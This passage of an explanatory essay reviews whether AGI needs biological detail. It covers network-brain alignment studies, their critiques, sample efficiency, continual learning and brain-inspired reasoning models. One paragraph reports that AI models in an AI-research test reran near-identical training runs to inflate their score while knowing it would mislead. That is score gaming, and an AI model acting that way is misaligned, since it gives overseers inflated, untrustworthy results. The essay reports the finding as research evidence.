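4. Compare the accuracy with the noise ceiling, the best score that any model could get, given that a brain responds a little differently each time.

The prediction for a stimulus s is

b + Σ wᵢhᵢ(s)

where hᵢ(s) is the output of unit i in one layer of the network. The researchers fit b and the weights wᵢ to the brain recordings but leave the network itself alone. Ahmed, Downer and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, explain why they allow only a weighted sum. With a more flexible formula, a network's first layer could predict anything that its later layers can, since the later layers are themselves calculated from the first.

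Suppose a neuron's responses to two showings of the same stimuli have a correlation of 0.25. Even a perfect model would then have a correlation of only √0.25 = 0.5 with the responses to a single showing, so 0.5 is the noise ceiling. A model with a correlation of 0.3 gets a corrected score of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

### Vision and hearing

The founding result for vision came from Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They showed two macaques 5,760 pictures of objects, such as cars, faces and fruit, against unrelated backgrounds. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last in a series of areas that recognise objects, and from 128 sites in V4, which provides most of IT's input.

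The researchers then generated thousands of small convolutional networks with different settings. Networks that sorted the pictures into categories more accurately also tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.78 among those optimised for sorting. The best of these predicted the neurons as well as networks optimised to predict them.

Next they built a larger network, using pictures of entirely different objects, that recognised objects about as well as people do. Its last layer explained 48.5 per cent of the explainable variation at a typical IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer before it best matched V4, at 51.7 per cent. A hypothetical model given only each picture's category predicted IT less well, so the resemblance wasn't due only to both systems distinguishing categories such as cars and faces. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion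 data can be resolved* reports a closer match for a later network, with a corrected correlation of 0.88 in IT, or about 77 per cent of the explainable variation.

However, these networks shared a design with the brain as well as a task, because convolutional networks took their layered structure from visual cortex. Yamins and colleagues concluded that neither the design nor the task was enough by itself. The task may not have to be object recognition. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* describes a network trained only to predict its next visual input, which developed units like the simple and complex cells of visual cortex and units sensitive to motion. If different tasks lead to similar responses, we can't infer from a resemblance which task shaped the brain.

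Ahmed and colleagues extended the method to hearing, where timing matters more. They played 499 English sentences and 303 monkey calls to three squirrel monkeys, and gave the same sounds to six speech-recognition networks with very different designs. They counted spikes in 50-millisecond intervals and analysed the recording sites that responded most consistently. For speech, these were 404 of the 1,718 sites.

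The best layers reached a corrected correlation of about 0.6 for speech at a typical site, or 36 per cent of the explainable variation. At a few sites they explained nearly all of it. Trained networks beat both untrained ones and the standard model, which works directly from the frequencies in the sound. The predictions captured changes within a few hundredths of a second, which is still much coarser than the timing of single spikes.

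But the networks that were best at recognising speech were not the best at predicting the responses of the monkeys' neurons, which isn't surprising, since squirrel monkeys don't need to recognise English words. Networks trained only on human speech also predicted the neurons' responses to monkey calls. The networks and the monkeys' brains probably need similar features of sound for different purposes, so "the task" in the argument has to mean something as broad as making sense of natural sounds.

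### Language

Language models are in some ways a better test than convolutional networks, because engineers didn't copy the transformer from the cortex. *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of recordings, which came from brain scans of people reading short passages, electrodes on the brains of people reading single sentences, and brain scans of people listening to stories.

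The best model overall, GPT2-XL, scored close to 100 per cent of the noise ceiling on the first two sets and 32 per cent on the third. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to fit the brain better, with a correlation of 0.44, while scores on other language tasks were not correlated with fit. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

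The ceilings were very low, though. The ceiling for the passages was a correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.82 for recordings from IT in monkeys, so a perfect score on the passages meant accounting for only about a tenth of the variation in the scans. Surprisingly, an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights still averaged about 51 per cent.

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings and found a serious flaw in the original analysis. It had divided sentences at random between fitting and testing, so a test sentence often had neighbours from the same passage among the sentences used for fitting, and brain scans taken close together in time tend to look alike. They built a model that used only which scans were close together in the same passage, with no information about language, and it outscored GPT2-XL.

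They then held back whole passages for testing. GPT2-XL now explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in the scans, and much simpler features could account for most of that:

| Recordings | Model | Simple features | Share of the model's success they account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | GPT2-XL, untrained | Length of the sentence and its position in the passage | 98 to 100 per cent |
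| Passages | GPT2-XL, trained | The same, plus a fixed meaning for each word regardless of context | 81 to 90 per cent |
| Single sentences | GPT2-XL, trained | Position of the word in the sentence | 82 per cent |

On the stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, a later paper by the same group, reports that the link between how well a model predicts words and how well it fits brain activity wasn't robust in these recordings either.

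The neuroscientist Sam Nastase, who builds models of this kind, acknowledged the flaw in a review in *Open reviews* (2025) but warned against dismissing the whole field. Most of the studies he checked had kept neighbouring scans together. The sets of recordings were also small and unusual, with five to ten people in each. Other researchers had found the same link with next-word prediction in scans of 100 people and magnetic recordings of 95.

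These replies make a convincing case for the link, but it has more than one possible explanation. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* suggests that learning to predict words may just lead a model to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, including whatever the brain is doing. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) makes this more plausible. It found that models predicted brain activity in speakers of Mandarin, English and French, but the probability a model gave each word did not explain why some of its layers fit the brain activity better than others.

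Some researchers had also thought they could see the brain predicting upcoming words, because they could use a word's meaning to estimate brain activity from before the person heard it. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* that neighbouring words carry information about each other, so this result could occur without the brain predicting anything. When someone has just heard "Statue of", their brain activity is related to those words, and a researcher who knows that the next word is "Liberty" can guess what that activity looks like.

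In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) reports the most negative recent result. To pass, a model had to beat a series of controls, such as random features and text in the wrong order, and reproduce the pattern of responses across the brain. None of 146 comparisons passed. However, the models' predictions correlated positively with the recordings in only 35 of 414 preliminary tests, so there was very little predictive success to explain. In two sets of recordings, Jia also used one brain recording in place of a model to predict another. In one of those sets, the brain recording failed the pattern test too. Jia doesn't present the result as a general verdict on language models.

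### Different systems with the same score

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, object to the whole method of inferring that a network resembles the brain because it predicts brain activity. They argue that networks make these predictions while processing images very differently from brains, just as a digital clock perfectly predicts a mechanical clock although the two have almost nothing in common inside.

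Much of the evidence against a close resemblance comes from behaviour. If a picture has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people call it a cat, but many networks call it an elephant because they rely on texture. When experimenters added to each photograph a single, barely visible pixel whose position indicated the category, networks learned to use the pixel and ignore the object. Networks and people also tend to get different pictures wrong. In one comparison, they agreed on which pictures were hard only about as often as expected by chance.

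Networks that work in these ways can still score well. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* concerns a related measure of whether two systems treat the same pairs of pictures as similar. Bowers and colleagues describe a network that classified pictures by small patches of pixels and matched monkey IT as closely as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The experimenters had to position the patches carefully to get this result, so it shows that a high score can mislead, but not that it usually does.

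Networks with very different architectures also get similar scores, and a single network's score can vary widely between similar tests. Bowers and colleagues mention a network that scored 0.783 on one set of recordings from the primary visual cortex and 0.245 on another. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested the method on data when they knew which model had produced it. They used each of 20 vision models in turn to simulate human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out, then fitted all 20 models to the results. The model that had produced the judgements didn't always fit them best.

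According to HealthCapital, a team led by Adrien Doerig gave a language model written descriptions of everyday scenes and used its output to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of those scenes. The model received only text, so it can't have been processing images as the people were. Its output and their brain activity both carried information about what the scenes contained.

Modellers have answered some of these criticisms with better tests. A network with more independent dimensions may predict brain activity better simply because it provides more features to choose from. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the match for language persists when the number of dimensions is reduced, and that it is specific to models trained on human language. *Only Brains Align with Brains* tests whether a model that matches one brain region also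 relates to the other regions as that region does. These relations are very similar from person to person, but even top-ranked models often fail to reproduce them, and models with equal scores on the usual measure differ sharply on this test.

Others accept the criticism and want to improve the models. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) agree that networks often use different strategies from people, and attribute the difference to how engineers train them. In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) argues that although nobody built AI models to explain the brain, researchers can alter them and see what changes, as biologists do with laboratory animals.

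### What a resemblance says about biological detail

Even if a network's activity matched brain recordings perfectly, most of the brain's machinery would remain hidden. Each point in a brain scan combines the activity of roughly 100,000 neurons, and recordings from single neurons show how each one responds but not how it produces the response. A close match can therefore show that a system without dendrites can carry much of the same information, but not whether a monkey's brain needs its dendrites. The first finding is more useful to an engineer.

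For an engineer, a network's abilities without dendrites are better evidence of whether dendrites are needed than its resemblance to a brain. Resemblance is more useful for guessing at abilities that nobody has tested. If a network represents objects as a brain does, other networks should be able to use that representation in the ways that the rest of the brain does. Such guesses call for caution, because networks that rely on texture or stray pixels can do well on ordinary photographs and still mistake a cat for an elephant.

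A poor fit is harder to interpret, because the network may lack some important piece of biology or may have had the wrong training data or task. The brain activity it fails to predict may also be unimportant. When Yamins and colleagues compared activity across whole populations, their network's pattern of similarities between pictures matched that of inferior temporal (IT) cortex almost as closely as noise allowed. They suggested that much of the activity the network failed to predict at single sites might be irrelevant to recognising objects.

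Linsley and Serre found that networks' strategies became less like people's as the networks became larger and more accurate. The evidence is mixed, because Bowers and colleagues cite work in which networks trained on far more pictures made mistakes somewhat more like people's. But if accuracy can rise while resemblance falls, a biological detail that makes a network more like a brain need not make it better at seeing.

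To find out whether a missing detail matters for intelligence, researchers have to change the network and measure what it can do. Merlin and Toneva (2026) came fairly close to this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, where they trained language models to fit brain recordings badly. These models did substantially worse on language tasks than similar models that fit the brain well. Whatever the models have in common with brains is evidently useful for language, but it may just be information about what words mean, which the training could have damaged. Both groups of models also lacked dendrites and neuromodulators, so the experiment doesn't test whether those details matter.

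## What brains still do better, and whether the missing ingredient is biological

People learn from far less data than AI systems do, they keep learning all their lives, and their brains run on about 20 watts. They also seem better at inventing new methods, at least in AI research. If any of these advantages depends on biological detail that engineers can't easily replace, AGI might have to wait for advances in neuroscience.

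### Where the gaps stand in late 2026

A twelve-year-old has heard something like 100 million words. Several developers of open language models have reported training on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which are fragments of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. These models were therefore trained on roughly 100,000 to 300,000 times as many words as the child has heard. They also hold far more knowledge than any child, but nobody has trained a language model to a twelve-year-old's general competence using only as many words as a child hears.

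Most language models learn nothing permanent once people start using them, because their weights stay fixed. A model can pick up a new notation from the text in front of it, or save notes for later, but its underlying skill doesn't change. Researchers have begun to narrow this gap. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, describes a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, who let a language model adjust its own weights. They tested this by damaging the model and having it repair the fault, and larger models did better. Repairing damage still falls far short of getting better at a job over a year. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model (a network that predicts the consequences of actions) that adjusts during planning if its predictions turn out wrong.

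Continual learning already works in some narrow industrial settings. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from Bosch, which introduced new product configurations while older ones stayed in use. Methods designed to learn the new configurations without forgetting the old ones reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives.

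The evidence on inventing new methods is mixed. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours each on graphics chips, without internet access, to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, apparently by adapting older methods, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score, although their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Newer models that had probably read the human paper did better but still didn't match its result, so models seem to have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

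This was a single task, but Prime Intellect also found no fundamentally new method in its own tests of AI research, though models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable introduced new ideas in a contest to train a small image-recognition network as fast as possible, whereas earlier models had mostly adjusted existing settings. AI has also helped to prove new results in mathematics, so it can produce original ideas. Its weakness seems to be in open-ended research, where results are noisy and no one can quickly check whether an idea is good.

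The energy gap depends on what we count. A brain running at 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for training the largest version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model, on chips rated at 700 watts. At full power that comes to about 21,600 megawatt-hours, or 6,000 times as much as the brain. But a company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. In 2025 Google put the energy for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant at 0.24 watt-hours, and a brain uses that much in

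0.24 watt-hours ÷ 20 watts = 0.012 hours, or about 43 seconds.

If a person would need several minutes to write the same answer, the machine has used less energy than the person's brain. The brain's energy advantage is therefore much less clear once training is over. This doesn't show that machines are more efficient in general, because AI agents use far more energy on long tasks than on a single request.

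### The debate over sample efficiency

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI has improved mainly because companies have given it more and better data, and that it learns only a little more efficiently than before. Companies pay hundreds of specialists to write examples and marking criteria for a single skill, such as polishing Word documents. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times and learn from the attempts that succeeded, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

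He also points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He attributes this to rivals being able to train on a model's answers but not copy its maker's private training tricks. That is plausible but weak evidence, because researchers also publish their ideas and change employers.

People often reply that evolution has already done most of the training for us. Patel doubts this because the genome is small, and thinks evolution more likely found good settings and loss functions.

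Another reply is that brains are simply bigger, since larger networks learn more from each example. The usual formula for the loss of a language model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where E is the loss that no amount of size or data would remove. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to hundreds of training runs and got α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. If a developer divides a fixed computing budget between size and data in the best way, the size term comes out at β/α, or 0.82, of the data term. An infinitely large network would have no size term at all. Its data term could therefore be 1.82 times larger with the same total loss, which reduces the data it needs by a factor of

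1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten, which is far smaller than the gap of 100,000. The calculation is questionable because it extends the formula far beyond any network that Hoffmann's team trained. People are also worse than even small language models at guessing the next word, so loss may be a poor measure of what people learn so efficiently. Still, the formula doesn't support the claim that size explains the whole gap.

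An essay published on the forum LessWrong in the same month argued that most of the gap disappears once the comparison is fair. The first of several causes it gave for the gap was prior experience. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do.

Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much this kind of knowledge matters. They asked people to play a simple video game with ladders, keys and monsters, then changed its appearance but not the underlying game. In some versions, plain blocks replaced the recognisable objects, or background textures hid which surfaces a player could stand on. People finished the original in under two minutes, but needed more than 20 when the main visual clues were all disguised. Many said they resorted to memorising moves. Most of these changes made little difference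 to a learning program on a smaller, related game, because it started without such knowledge.

The essay's second cause is size, which may matter most in cars. A Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has more than 4,000 times as many synapses. Equating one synapse with one parameter is very rough, but a network that has to fit in a car is clearly too small for its size to make up for a lack of data.

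The third cause is model-based learning, in which a system learns to predict what its actions will do and then practises on the outcomes it predicts. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program of this kind, had about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games and beat the human benchmark on 15. It failed badly at some of the others, such as Private Eye, where rewards are rare and it scored 100 against a human score of about 70,000. Little of the training of today's language models works this way.

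The last cause of the gap is what evolution built in, such as curiosity. Programs rewarded for finding something new do much better at games where points are rare. The essay concludes that engineers already know roughly how to close most of the gap, but that most of the remedies use more computation to learn more from each example.

Steve Byrnes replied that the essay had misread his driving example. He agreed that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours with billions of miles of driving data, but said nobody has a general learning program that could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argued, someone would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay's author gave a 60 per cent chance that a vastly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with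 a few known improvements, could match a human driver after about two years of varied driving, which is much longer than 30 hours. The author also accepted that some ideas are still missing. The remaining disagreement was mainly about how unfamiliar those ideas would be and how much computing power they would need.

They also disagreed about the importance of sensory data. The essay estimates that by the age of 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a large language model's training text contains. Byrnes replied that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of our sensory data, yet people blind from birth are just as capable except at tasks that need sight. He said much the same of deafblind people. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern adds that most sensory input is highly repetitive, as it is for someone who looks at a screen all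 day.

The evidence from blindness is the best reason to think a gap remains once unfair comparisons are removed, but we can't tell from it what causes the gap. Byrnes himself thinks AI lacks a better model-based learning algorithm, and he doesn't expect to find it in the chemistry of neurons.

### What the advocates of neuroscience want to know

In 2023 Anthony Zador and more than 20 colleagues, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, called for much more investment in research that combines neuroscience and AI. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match a living one, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam. They reasoned that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while language and abstract thought appeared only recently. They mostly want to understand the brain at Marr's algorithmic level,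 though their interest in energy efficiency also extends to the hardware.

AI has since become very good at mathematics and programming without first learning to build dams, so passing the test seems less necessary for abstract thought than it did in 2023. It is still a good test of physical skill. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while robots still can't do complicated, open-ended work by themselves after millions of hours of demonstrations.

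The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks the most important thing evolution produced was the brain's loss functions. This is mainly a claim about Marr's computational level, because it concerns what the brain learns to achieve. Testing it might still require detailed wiring maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem, but an engineer who knew what a circuit rewarded could write that into a program without copying the circuit. Byrnes has written extensively about these circuits and doubts that they explain much of the gap in ability.

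Seol (2026) argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that AI relies too much on one structure. Areas of the cortex differ in the thickness of their layers and the types of cell they contain, whereas engineers use much the same transformer for text, pictures and sound. Seol compares the transformer to a hippocampus and would use it only for remembering events. Separate modules would handle vision, hearing, working memory and the choice of actions. This proposal uses evidence from the implementational level to choose algorithms but doesn't require engineers to copy the brain's cells.

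Seol's main example is the convolutional network, whose specialised structure reduced the number of pictures it needed for training. This is a fair point about sample efficiency, but transformers later worked without that structure. The ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex also weaken Seol's case, although they saw less sharply than normal ferrets.

Gwern asks why, if the brain's design is so much better, neuroscience has given AI so little. The learning rules proposed as biologically realistic have at best roughly matched backpropagation. Gwern suggests that people may learn efficiently because their brains are enormous compared with the amount they have to learn. An engineer might get the same effect by training a huge network on a small, varied set of examples, in steps so large that it can't memorise them and has to find general rules. Gwern calls this speculative. If it worked,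 the efficiency of human learning would have more to do with size and training than with biological detail.

### Taking a brain-inspired model apart

Brain-inspired systems usually differ from ordinary ones in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell whether the biology helped. Researchers have checked this unusually thoroughly for one such system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). It uses three ideas from the brain: higher areas guide lower ones, different areas work at different speeds, and feedback loops gradually improve an answer.

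Their model has a fast network and a slow one. The fast network updates its state several times while working on a puzzle x,

z_fast ← f_fast(z_fast, z_slow, x),

and then the slow network updates once:

z_slow ← f_slow(z_slow, z_fast).

After a few rounds, the model computes an answer from the slow state. It can then repeat the process up to 16 times, each time starting from where it stopped.

The model had just 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 examples. It scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's far larger o3-mini scored 34.5 per cent. The result attracted a lot of attention, partly because it seemed to vindicate brain-inspired design.

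ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles, tested the model on hidden ones, where it scored 32 per cent, and then investigated why it worked. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), reports that replacing the two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size gave a score within about five percentage points, without any tuning. The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing a second pass during training added 13 points, and allowing eight passes doubled the score. This loop resembles feedback in the brain, but AI researchers had used similar loops for years.

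The score was also weaker evidence of general reasoning than it appeared. Each puzzle came with an identifying code, and the model could attempt only puzzles whose codes were in its training data. When ARC Prize trained it only on the worked examples from the test puzzles, it still scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent after full training.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, then replaced both networks with a single smaller one and dropped the biological interpretation. The slow state became simply the current answer, and the fast state became rough working. The simpler model did better on every test:

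| Test | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tiny Recursive Model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 5 to 7 million |
| Very hard Sudoku | 55% | 87% |
| Large mazes | 75% | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder set | 5% | 8% |

One of the biologically motivated choices had hurt performance. Wang and colleagues sent error signals back through only the last step of each network, partly to save memory and partly because a brain is unlikely to replay a whole chain of calculations in reverse. When Jolicoeur-Martineau used the same shortcut in the smaller model, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4 to 56.5 per cent. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the smaller model also depends on the identifying codes, and that voting over 1,000 attempts accounts for almost 11 points of its ARC-AGI-1 score.

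The two networks in the original model don't seem to have fixed roles as planner and worker either. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) tested this by altering each network's state separately. In Sudoku the developing solution was mainly in the slow state, but in mazes the developing route was mainly in the fast one. A transformer with only one state, applied repeatedly, solved slightly more Sudoku puzzles than the hierarchical model.

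The idea of different speeds has held up better. The Tiny Recursive Model's Sudoku score dropped to 71.9 per cent when it had to keep its answer and its rough working in the same state. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, solved this problem by letting different parts of a single state change at different rates:

s ← (1 − a)s + a × o

Here o is the network's latest output. The parts of the state where a is 1 keep only that output, while the parts where a is 1/49 change slowly and blend the results of many steps. The model reads its answer from the slower half. The model beat the Tiny Recursive Model by 3.8 points on Sudoku and 5.4 on ARC-AGI-1, and matched it on mazes. Glass and colleagues think the slow parts help by making it harder to memorise the training puzzles.

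So these models benefited from working at several speeds, which is a very general feature of the brain, but not from the more specific imitation of cortical hierarchy. Engineers had used networks with several speeds long before 2025. All of these models are small puzzle-solvers, and the same changes might have different effects in a large language model.

### Replay, a borrowed idea that helped

When a network learns a new task, it often overwrites what it learned from earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2020 Gido van de Ven and colleagues reduced it by imitating the replay of memories in the hippocampus. Their network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, a few kinds at a time. It generated patterns of its own internal activity for the earlier objects and trained on these alongside the new ones, without storing any old photographs. It retained far more than networks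 that only protected their important weights, though still less than a network that learned all 100 kinds together.

*Teaching AI to Remember* (2025) lists several other studies in which replay modelled on the brain reduced forgetting. *ARROW* (2026) describes a similar benefit in world models, but warns that they often have to store millions of past samples. *NeuroSynth* (2026) is more tentative, concluding only that copying how the hippocampus and cortex share the work of memory "may improve" the balance between keeping old skills and learning new ones.

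Replay is a good example of neuroscience being useful, but the idea that helped was simple and involves no particular kind of neuron. It was to practise old material while learning new material. Engineers who have kept the old data can mix it into the new training, as developers of language models do. Generating substitutes for the old data is more useful to companies like Bosch, whose machines produce too much data to keep.

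### Which gaps could hold up AGI

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly AI researchers. Of these, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates every system in the tests of AI research above, and most forecasters have since turned out to be too pessimistic about AI. The question also wasn't about neuroscience, so someone who doubted that scaling was enough could still expect the missing ideas to come from computer science.

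Kokotajlo tests appeals to the brain by asking whether AGI needs the property in question, and whether engineers would be slow to supply it once their networks matched the brain in size and training. Energy efficiency fails the first part of the test, because a machine that uses a thousand times as much power as a brain can still be an AGI, just as the Wright Flyer could still fly. High energy costs could delay its widespread use, though copying the way dendrites save on communication might reduce them.

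The ability to invent new methods passes the first part under demanding definitions, such as one that requires a machine to devise general relativity. But nobody has identified a biological mechanism that produces this ability in people, let alone shown that a computer would need it. The gap in this ability matters more for timing. Patel describes the AI companies' plan as automating AI research first and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Owen and Bye's results suggest that the models of mid-2026 weren't ready to do this, but successive models differ enough that the results may soon be out of date.

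Continual learning is harder to dismiss. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI requires the ability to store new long-term memories, and many jobs depend on months of accumulated experience. Saved notes may be enough for some of those jobs, but probably not for surgery or mechanical repair. On the second part of the test, engineers already have several partial solutions, only some of them based on the brain. The main difficulty is making them work in large, general systems.

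Whether an AGI needs human sample efficiency depends on the definition of AGI and the work the system has to do. Patel accepts that a company can train a model very wastefully and still profit, because it spreads the cost over billions of uses. That works for common tasks with plenty of examples, but much less well for a job that presents new problems every day or for a robot in an unfamiliar house. Such a model also doesn't meet a definition based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

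It is too early to say whether engineers would be slow to match this efficiency. The largest language models are rumoured to have around ten trillion parameters, while the brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses. If a network as large as the brain, with some form of model-based learning, still needed 100,000 times as many words as a child, that would be strong evidence that engineers lack an important learning method. They might find it by studying the brain, but they would probably need to know only how the cortex learns, not what every part of its cells does.
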